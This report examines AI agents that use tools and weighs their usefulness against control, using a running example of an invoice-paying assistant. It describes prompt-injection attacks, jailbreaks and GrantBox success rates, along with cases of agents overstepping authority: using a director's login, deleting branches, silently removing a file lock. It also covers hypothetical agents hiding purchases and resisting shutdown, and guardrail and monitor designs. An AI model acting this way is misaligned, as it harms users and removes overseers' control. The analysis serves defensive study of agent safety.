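# Restricting AI Agents That Plan and Act: Usefulness Against Control

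## What changes when a language model can plan and use tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing steps towards a goal and using tools to carry them out. A tool is any function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a browser, a mailbox, a payment service or a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands). Businesses and individuals use agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and handle office work. Agents are useful because people give them access to their systems and let them work without checking each step. But this also means that a mistake, an outsider's trick or a user's bad intentions can cause damage before anyone has looked. The people who build, buy and regulate agents therefore disagree about how much permission and autonomy to give them. Permissions are what an agent is technically able or allowed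 to read, change or send, and autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding or approving the step.

### Adding tools, memory and a loop to a chatbot

A chatbot returns text, and nothing happens until a person acts on it, which provides a safeguard without anyone having to design one. If the chatbot drafts a reply to a supplier with the wrong sum in it, the supplier receives the error only if someone reads the draft, misses the mistake and sends it.

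A tool that only reads is the mildest addition. It lets the model look facts up instead of reconstructing them from its training. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested this by connecting PaLM-540B, a Google language model, to a small Wikipedia interface and sorting by hand a sample of its right and wrong answers to questions that need facts from several articles. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the model's failures when it reasoned without the tool and none when it used the tool. However, searches that returned nothing useful made up 23% of the failures with the tool and tended to derail the reasoning that followed. The overall score on these questions was slightly lower with the tool (27.4% against 29.4%), but the score on checking factual claims was higher (60.9% against 56.3%). Reading also creates a less visible problem, because whoever wrote the web page, email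 or file now contributes to the text the model works from.

When a language model has tools that write, send, delete or pay, its output can take effect without a person acting on it. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe this as turning failures of text generation into side effects in the world. They point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database.

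Memory, meaning notes that the system stores and reloads later, saves users from repeating themselves and lets work continue over days, but it also preserves bad notes. Natanzi and Tang list hazards including stale documents, stored text that reads like an instruction, and one user's data appearing in another user's session.

A language model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop of planning, calling tools and reading the results. Suppose the office manager of a small firm connects an assistant to the firm's mailbox, shared files and payment service, and gives it the goal of paying the month's supplier invoices. The model writes a plan to find the invoices, check each one against the orders in the shared files, pay those that match and send the manager a list. It then makes a tool call to search the mailbox. The software around the model runs the search and adds the nine messages it finds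 to the text the model reads next. One message has no attachment and points to a file in the shared folder, so the model revises its plan and opens that file before paying. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as done or the software stops it.

Yao and colleagues formalized this. At step t the model has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation from outside and each a is an action, and it picks the next action based on that context. They also treated reasoning in words as an action, one that changes nothing outside and only lengthens the context. A model using this method, shown only one or two worked examples, beat earlier systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. This dependence on context also creates risks, because the context includes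 every earlier mistake and every sentence an outsider managed to get in front of the model.

That paper appeared in October 2022. On 30 March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program in which OpenAI's GPT-4 split a user's goal into sub-tasks and worked through them without further prompting, browsing the web and handling files as needed. It became very popular but worked rather badly. It ran up bills, compounded its own errors and repeated sub-tasks endlessly, a problem Yao and colleagues had already noticed in their own system. In late 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. By 2025 businesses were buying coding and customer-support agents as ordinary products, and makers of browsers and operating systems had begun to build agents into their software. In *Auto mode is now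 the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that from 14 August 2026, on most plans for Anthropic's coding agent, new sessions would start in a mode where the agent acts without asking a person to approve each step.

### Choosing each step, or fixing a plan first

A ReAct agent, named after the 2022 paper, picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. The main alternative is for the model to write a full plan at the start and then carry it out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to the planned design, concedes that step-by-step agents adapt better and that a plan, in its simplest form, is rigid. For example, if a message says that an invoice is in a shared folder, a step-by-step assistant opens the folder after reading the message, while an assistant with a fixed plan to pay invoices from attachments skips that invoice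 or stops and asks.

One argument for planning first is security. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that the step-by-step loop is insecure by design on the open web, because the model reads content from strangers immediately before it chooses what to do. That content can then help determine which actions the agent takes, whereas in an ordinary program it would only be data for actions the programmer had already fixed. The paper also argues that such agents are inefficient because they act on what is currently in view and cannot plan far beyond it.

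The two designs overlap. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, the part that carries out the plan can be a simple program that works through a list, a small model that matches each item to a tool, or a complete ReAct agent that handles one item at a time. Agents that "plan first" can therefore differ in how strictly they must follow the plan. An agent that may rewrite its plan after reading a stranger's email regains flexibility, but also much of its exposure to malicious instructions.

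### Five sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: an honest mistake, overeager behaviour, prompt injection, and a misaligned model (one that pursues its own goal). The list covers threats to the user, so it leaves out a fifth source of danger, a user who wants to cause harm. The firm's assistant can go wrong in all five ways with the same three tools.

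An agent makes an honest mistake when it has a fact wrong. For example, it might pay the wrong supplier because two suppliers have similar names. Anthropic describes a similar case from its own incident log, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. According to Anthropic, agents that make honest mistakes typically misjudge how far the consequences of an action reach, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy.

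An overeager action is a step that an agent takes to finish its task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. An agent can take one even when it has every fact right. For example, the payment service requires a director's approval above a certain sum, and the assistant finds the director's login in the shared files and uses it. Better information would have stopped the payment to the wrong supplier but not this one, because the assistant lacks the authority to approve it. Anthropic has logged cases in which agents deleted branches (parallel versions of a codebase) on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and tried to alter a live database. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that found a file someone had deliberately locked, recognised the lock as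 a protection, removed it and never told the user. Its messages presented each step as a routine repair of permissions, so a person skimming the log would have seen nothing odd.

Vague requests can lead agents to take actions the user did not authorise. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received the same request to tidy up a project. Each kept a different set of files, and three of them destroyed a backup of the project's settings. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on tasks they can finish without guessing what the user would allow. Each of its 648 test cases has a permitted route that takes effort but is enough to finish the job, and a tempting shortcut that the user has not authorised. A loose instruction that forces the agent to guess therefore can't explain why an agent takes the shortcut in these tests.

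*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of how often agents overstep. The study expanded 44 documented cases of overstepping into 286 tasks and ran four models on each, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent harnesses (the software that surrounds the model, runs its tool calls and manages its context). Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model and harness. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). They overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user before finishing (14.0% against 21.6%), but this is a correlation, and agents may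 ask more often in situations where they are less likely to overstep anyway.

The paper reads too much into its 19.2% overstep rate when it concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overstep. The researchers built every task from a case in which some agent had already gone too far, so the rate applies to situations with a known temptation, which are presumably less common in ordinary work. But they counted only the oversteps they had listed in advance for each task, which could make the rate too low.

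In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content an agent will read, so that it does the attacker's task instead of its user's. One of the nine emails contains a line, in white text on a white background, telling any assistant that processes the mailbox to forward the contracts folder to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them, in this case a sender who could never open the folder directly.

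The weakness comes from how language models process text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack by marking the input as data, which the database will then never execute. A language model has no such marking. It receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the stranger's email as a single run of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of the text, or label the email as untrusted, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks the flaw may never have a complete fix, and that designers should treat the model as "inherently confusable" and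 limit what it could do when confused.

A model might also pursue a goal of its own. Suppose the assistant pays all nine invoices correctly, but also buys itself computing time through the payment service and leaves the charge off the manager's list. Nobody tricked it, and the purchase did not help with the task. An overeager agent might well report what it had done if asked, whereas an agent with a separate goal could have reason to hide it. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, but that was before the summer of 2026, when agents under test at AI companies broke into other organisations' systems. This is the most disputed of the five sources because it rests mostly on expectations about more capable models.

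Finally, the user may want the harm. Suppose the office manager tells the assistant to send customers invoices for goods they never ordered. The agent makes no error, and no outsider is involved. The model may refuse, but users can try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Natanzi and Tang note that a jailbreak that produces only forbidden text in a chatbot can become a command to send or execute something in a connected agent. Asking the manager to approve each action may catch a payment to the wrong supplier, but it won't prevent fraud the manager intends, because the manager would approve it.

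### How errors accumulate over many steps

Unintentional mistakes are more likely to ruin longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then the agent completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the chance is about 90%.

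*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the longest task an agent can complete with probability s, which is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the probability of getting each step right. For a 50% chance of success, an agent that is 99% accurate per step can manage about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can manage about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single questions, therefore lets the agent complete a task ten times as long. This optimistic reading of the same arithmetic helps explain why people began trusting agents with long jobs fairly suddenly.

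Neither assumption behind the formula holds exactly. Real steps are not independent. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, explains that an early error changes the situation in which the agent makes all its later decisions, and the faulty intermediate result returns as input. If the assistant misreads a currency in the first invoice and saves the wrong exchange rate to a file, it will repeat the error when it pays the other eight. Sinha and colleagues found a subtler effect. They gave models the trivial job of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and supplied the complete plan so that only execution could fail. Qwen3-32B, the best model they tested this way, made almost no errors on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half its runs contained an error. They then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the worse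 the models did on the next turn, and larger models were no less prone to this.

Agents can also do better than the formula implies, because they can notice and repair errors. How well they do this depends a good deal on whether anything outside the model signals the error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, reports that models correcting themselves without an external check do so unreliably and sometimes make their answers worse. A coding agent has a check whenever a program fails to run. The invoice assistant has one if the payment service rejects an account number, but not if the assistant pays a real account that belongs to the wrong firm. Small models recover poorly even when they can see tool results. *ReflectPO* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through two sets of multi-step tasks and found errors in 79% of runs on one and 96% on the other. The model later corrected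 only about 19% of its faulty steps.

Larger and newer models do much better. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the testing organisation METR reviewed failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes, while an older GPT-4 repeated actions that had failed. Sinha and colleagues found that "thinking" models, which work through a problem in text before answering, no longer got worse after seeing their own errors. One of them, GPT-5, could complete over 2,100 steps of the running-total task in a single turn.

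Researchers have not settled whether agents grow more or less reliable as a task proceeds. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's results fit a constant rate of failure, under which doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. That suggested agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

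*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across a collection of tasks cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a run, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure at each step and half carry a constant 5%. The average risk starts at 3%. By step 50, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, nearly nine in ten of the remaining runs are on easy tasks, and the average risk has dropped to about 1.5%, though no agent has improved. The objection seems right, and the remedy is to run the same task many times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length directly over 10,664 runs. In 28 of its 36 pairings of model and task, success fell geometrically with length, as a constant risk per step predicts. In the others, strong models stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply,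 so a good record on short tasks can be a poor guide to performance on longer ones.

The formula also counts failures without measuring their consequences, which matter more when an agent has write access. A failed task in these experiments only produces a wrong total, but an assistant that makes an error on the sixth invoice has already sent five payments and may send three more.

### What the GrantBox experiment found

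*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines both prompt injection and the choice between the two kinds of loop. Earlier security tests had mostly used simplified imitations of tools. The researchers built a test environment, GrantBox, around ten real tool servers offering 122 tools, including email, the note-taking service Notion, file storage, the version-control program Git and cloud computer management. GrantBox runs inside an isolated container that they could reset after each attack.

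A language model generated 100 legitimate requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason. The malicious requests aimed to steal data, destroy it, disrupt infrastructure, tamper with a user's workspace or exhaust resources. For each legitimate request, the researchers picked five malicious requests at random and planted them in content the agent would encounter. Each of four models faced the resulting 500 attacks twice, once choosing its actions step by step and once writing a plan first. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

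| Model | Step by step | Plan first | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% | −20.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% | −9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% | +2.0 |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% | −11.5 |

Making a plan before acting helped three of the four models, two of them substantially. DeepSeek's rise is small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plan gives the model something to compare an intruding instruction with, and that GPT-5 and Gemini are better at sticking to plans. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. The models also resisted attacks on infrastructure and attempts to destroy data more than tampering with a workspace, especially in planning mode, where they often asked for confirmation before doing something irreversible.

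The gap is limited evidence that plans protect agents. Four in five attacks still worked on the agents that planned. In GrantBox, the plan guided the agent but did not confine it, so these figures do not measure a design in which software refuses every tool call missing from the plan. The researchers also did not report how often each kind of agent completed the legitimate request, so readers can't tell whether planning made agents safer at the same work or safer because they did less of it. The researchers say that planning may leave an agent less able to handle the unexpected.

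Both high averages also need to be read with care, because the researchers tested the models with no added defences and with attacks written to persuade. On InjecAgent, an older set of 1,054 test cases, GPT-4 followed planted instructions 24% of the time, according to *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026). In the authorisation tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, newer models overstepped in 17.6% of the matched tasks with malicious instructions. Such figures depend heavily on how good the attack is, and 90% is not an estimate of how often an agent reading ordinary email gets hijacked. However, an attacker chooses the wording and can try again, so results against carefully written attacks are more relevant to deciding what an agent may access or change.

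### The permission that does the work

The standard answer in computer security is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. The invoice assistant does not need to delete files, so it should not have permission to, and then neither a mistake nor a planted instruction can make it delete any. David C relays a stricter rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the firm would let the stranger do.

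Both rules remove the permissions a task doesn't need, which for many tasks is most of them. They help less with the permissions that remain. The stricter rule prevents the assistant from doing its job of paying invoices that arrive by email, because no firm lets its suppliers operate its bank account. Ordinary least privilege leaves the assistant with access to the mailbox, the order files and the payment service, which is enough to allow the payment to the wrong supplier, the use of the director's login, the leaked contracts, the hidden purchase and the fraud.

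Permissions cover functions such as sending, deleting or paying, but the manager authorised the assistant to use them for one purpose, to settle what the firm owes. Zhang, Li and colleagues built this difference into their tests by always leaving the forbidden action technically possible, on the principle that being able to delete a file is not permission to delete it. A payment service can check that the assistant holds a valid login and that the account has funds. To check whether the firm owes the money, someone has to read the emails and the order files, and the manager gave the assistant the job so that she wouldn't have to. If she withdraws the payment tool, the assistant can still find and check the invoices and draw up the list, but she has to enter nine payments by hand.

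## The case for stopping short of full autonomy

An assistant that finds and checks the invoices but leaves the payments to the manager is close to what some critics of agents have long wanted. The critics disagree about where to stop. A group at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, accepts agents with real tools and objects only to people handing over control completely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worries about agents more capable than people, and wants to build powerful AI that has no goals of its own. A 2012 proposal would let AI work out the best action and leave a person to take it.

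### Who controls the program

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025, revised October 2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues rank AI systems by how much the model controls the steps a program takes. They adapted their scale from a Hugging Face post introducing a library for building agents.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still control | The invoice assistant at this level |
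|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything | Summarises an invoice the manager pastes in |
| 2. Router | Which fixed path the program takes | How each function works | Sorts invoices from other mail, and fixed code does the rest |
| 3. Tool call | How to run a function, including the details it acts on | What the program does | Fills in the payee and amount for one payment |
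| 4. Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Works through the mailbox until it has paid every invoice |
| 5. Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing | Writes and runs its own program for dealing with the firm's bills |

They mainly argue that risk to people grows as people give up more control. To support this, they collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They grouped these under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how each value would fare as autonomy increased. Some results were mixed. For instance, a more autonomous agent can take more work off its user, but its chains of errors can take longer to find and fix. They found only increased risk for privacy, safety and security.

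The safety argument is that actions which look harmless one by one can combine into something harmful in ways that are hard to predict. The rules people write for an agent cover a limited range of situations, and an agent that creates new processes can keep moving outside that range. On security, the paper argues that developers at the first four levels control the code an agent can reach, so they can stop it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code could open a breach they never foresaw. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. That example supports having a person check a computer's assessment before any irreversible act, which is a broader rule than a ban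 on the top level.

None of this measures how much harm occurs at each level, and the scale fits the argument imperfectly because the levels describe who decides the program's course, while the damage also depends on permissions. An assistant at level 3 that chooses the payee and amount for a single payment could empty the firm's account. An assistant at level 5 that writes its own code, but on a computer with no network connection and only copies of files, could do little harm beyond wasting time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, a danger that has little to do with writing code. Their claim is stronger if the permissions stay fixed, because an agent with the same bank login has more ways to go wrong when it makes more decisions unwatched.

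The paper concludes that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms. Its appendix does list benefits at the highest level of autonomy, including the complete automation of complex processes, so the claim is presumably that none of them outweighs the risks. The paper favors semi-autonomous systems with reliable overrides and ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits. It also argues that people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, if anyone builds it.

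### Where coding agents fall

The paper is inconsistent about where full autonomy begins. Its table puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, but the argument in the text is against systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The difference matters a great deal for coding agents, because their job is to write code and run it to see whether it works.

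Claude Code and its competitors are, according to the table, fully autonomous agents that nobody should have developed, even when a programmer reads and approves every command. According to the text, whether they are fully autonomous depends on how the programmer sets them up. A coding agent that can only reach one project folder inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its actions away from other files, networks and systems, runs new code within limits set in advance, so it falls below the threshold for full autonomy. The same agent with a programmer's full login and no approval prompts is at or above that threshold. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a second model judges actions as they come up, is harder to classify, because a judgement made on the spot may not count as a predefined constraint.

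The reading in the text makes more sense. In the table, people have no control at level 5, which is false of a coding agent whose user can refuse each command. The security argument also depends on whether new code can get past the limits. A sandbox that blocks outside connections blocks them for any code run inside it, including code the model has just written.

But this reading makes the position much milder than the paper's title suggests, since almost all software runs under some constraint. Mitchell and colleagues do not say how tight the constraints must be or who should set them. The constraints also have to work, and they failed in the break-ins of summer 2026.

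### What the user has left to do

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who makes the plan and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work and can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent leads, and the user is a consultant, who gives opinions and preferences but may have no way to take direct control. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password, or needs permission for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

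The paper describes one agent at all five levels to show that these levels are a design choice. At each level, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 5, it chooses the sources, downloads data, runs the analysis and delivers a finished report. A developer can therefore make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run calculations unattended all day.

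Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which grows with the tools an agent has and is close to what this report calls permissions. On this view, the office manager decides separately what the assistant can reach and how often it must check with her. She still has to make both decisions if she gets a better model, although she may be tempted to loosen both limits.

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea work. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulators and industry can build on such a scale. The framework adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

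For AI agents, however, the scales do not yet agree. A coding agent that waits for approval of every command is fully autonomous in the Hugging Face table but has low autonomy when rated by the user's role. An invoice assistant that runs every night on three fixed tools, and whose manager can only read its log or switch it off, is level 4 in the Hugging Face table but level 5 by the user's role.

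Researchers disagree even about whether full autonomy exists. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey that compares several autonomy scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in use. Feng and colleagues put the coding agent Devin at level 4 but The AI Scientist, a system that automates research, at level 5. Companies already sell ordinary programmers agents that count as fully autonomous under the Hugging Face table. A rule against "full autonomy" would therefore mean little unless it specified a scale.

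One use Feng and colleagues propose for their scale of autonomy levels is an autonomy certificate. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool. To find an agent's level, testers would run it alone on a set of tasks and then gradually add help from a user until it reached a required score.

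This test blurs the distinction the paper sets out to make. An agent might fail when working alone because its developers made it wait for approval, or because it isn't capable enough to finish the task. In the second case, a stronger model could raise the agent's level even if its developers didn't change how it was designed to treat the user.

The paper suggests that the risks of the top level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, a position nearly as cautious as that of Mitchell's group. The exceptions are closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and material so complex that a person's input would make the result worse. The paper also notes that the gap between levels 4 and 5 can be small in practice. If an agent needs only one click from its user to do what a fully autonomous agent does alone, the two carry similar risks.

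### Tools that advise and agents that act

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that AI leave every action to a person. He made the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces the passage. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person but only displays them. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

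Karnofsky described tools and agents as starting the same way, by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable results and other actions that score well. He argued that such a tool has no reason to trick anyone, because its instructions don't tell it to increase the quantity. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he thought they could choose the safer second step even for extremely advanced AI, and he expected such systems to work as tools by default.

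Separating planning from action also makes the safeguard easy to remove, because anyone who has the planner can connect it to software that carries out its plans. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) did something like this by putting a loop and a few tools around a model trained to predict text.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people will keep doing so, partly for economic reasons. A person who reviews each suggestion limits the speed of the whole process, under a rule known as Amdahl's law. If the person's part takes a share h of the original time, and a machine does everything else s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

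1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This can never exceed 1/h. If the person accounts for half the time, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed.

How much that matters depends on the job. Suppose the invoices used to take the manager an hour, including six minutes entering payments. A tool that does everything else could make the process almost ten times as fast, and letting it pay as well would save her only the last six minutes. In high-frequency trading, however, which is one of Branwen's examples, a firm that waits for a person loses the trade.

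He also expects people to become a source of errors as machines improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong part of the screen.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next will learn more efficiently than one that can't. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when acting is no use, because an agent can always choose only to answer questions.

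The economic prediction has been accurate so far. Businesses that already had chatbots went on to buy agents, and Anthropic has dropped step-by-step approval as the default on most of its coding plans. But the prediction is about what people will choose. Whether buyers gain as much as they hope has to be measured, and competition can push everyone towards a product that is worse for all of them.

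Branwen's argument about intelligence proves less than it seems to. Many of the "actions" he lists happen inside a computation, such as a neural network focusing on one part of an image, and a system can do that without access to email or a bank account. His proof is about the best possible agent, so it doesn't show that an actual agent will hold back when it should. The agents that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested often didn't.

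### Predicting without wanting anything

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, return to the idea of AI that only answers questions and give a detailed plan for keeping goals out of it. Their main fear is a misaligned model too capable for people to stop. They expect capable agents to try to stay in operation and gain resources, even if nobody intended it, because both help with almost any goal. Without claiming to know how likely a catastrophe is, they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back from a risk of extreme harm until they understand its likelihood.

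The proposal for a Scientist AI rests on the view that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals, meaning it prefers some outcomes to others. On this view, removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and almost no means of acting.

It would consist of a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data, and gives each a probability. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how likely Y is by averaging over the theories. In standard notation, where D is the data and the sum runs over every theory T, this is

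P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

A theory gets a higher probability if it is short and predicts the data well. Ten extra bits of length cut its initial probability by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues think this would lower the probability of any theory that contains a hidden agenda, because the agenda would add length without improving the predictions.

The training method is meant to keep goals out of both parts. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, attributes flattery and unintended goals in today's assistants to training them to please people. Developers would score a Scientist AI only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after it answers. Each question would have a single correct probability, given the data and the initial assumptions, which leaves the system little room to choose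 an answer for its effects. It would carry no memory from one question to the next. Its data would also distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that it learned to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge weak points in the plan. An answer can affect the world through whoever reads it, as when an election forecast changes how people vote, so they suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the answer has no influence. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. Karnofsky's tool has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues concede that technical measures alone won't prevent this, and also call for laws and treaties.

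### Using a predictor to guard an agent

A Scientist AI could also supervise agents, which is the best reply to the claim that agents will displace tools. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the software blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The agent can still do its job, and nobody has to read every request. Claude Code's automatic mode has a similar structure, but its checking model was trained in the kind of way that Bengio distrusts.

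Suppose the invoice assistant proposes to pay a supplier whose bank details changed in an email yesterday. The world model has two theories (all the numbers here are invented). The first, with a probability of 0.9, is that the supplier has changed banks, in which case paying carries a 1% chance of a serious loss to the firm. The second, with a probability of 0.1, is that a fraudster sent the email, in which case the chance is 91%. The estimated probability of harm is

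0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

If the firm sets the threshold at 5%, the guardrail blocks the payment, even though the innocent explanation is much more likely. A system that relied only on the most likely explanation would estimate the risk at 1% and allow the payment.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. It blocks an action when the log-odds of harm from acting exceed the log-odds of harm from abstaining by more than a threshold, α. Suppose paying an invoice carries a 10% chance of serious loss, or odds of 1 to 9, and leaving it unpaid carries a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. The first odds are 11 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 11 is about 2.4, so with α set at 2 the guardrail blocks the payment.

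Now suppose the supplier will stop deliveries tomorrow unless the firm pays, so waiting carries an 8% chance of a serious loss. The odds of harm from paying are then only about 1.3 times the odds from waiting. The logarithm of that ratio is about 0.25, so the payment goes through, although the plain 5% rule would have stopped it.

Both rules can let risk build up if the guardrail checks each action separately. A hundred actions that each carry an independent 1% chance of harm would all pass the 5% test, yet the chance that at least one does harm is about 63%. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to assess whole plans as well, or become stricter the longer the agent works.

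In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so that the AI cannot easily get round it. If Branwen is right that acting makes a system more intelligent, a guardrail that only predicts will fall behind the agents it supervises.

The 2025 paper offers scientific research as a counterexample. A predictor could estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty and propose the most informative ones for people to carry out. It would then get some of the benefit of choosing its own data, though more slowly than an agent that runs the experiments itself. The dispute is hard to settle by argument alone because it depends on how capable a real Scientist AI would be.

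### What LawZero has published since

LawZero is trying to build one. Its most substantial publication since 2025 is the paper with the log-odds rule, which gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause the kind of harm the paper considers, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. Such predictors should be rare among all the ones training could produce, and training gives no reward for becoming one. The central result is

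P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose predictors with randomly chosen starting values are grouped by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the theorem. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the process for separating claims from facts must achieve, but leave the algorithm for later.

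The argument addresses only the risk that a predictor develops goals of its own. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompt injection or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. For the invoice assistant, it therefore addresses one of the five sources of harm, the misaligned model, and only in the guardrail. The fraudster's email could still fool both the guardrail and the assistant.

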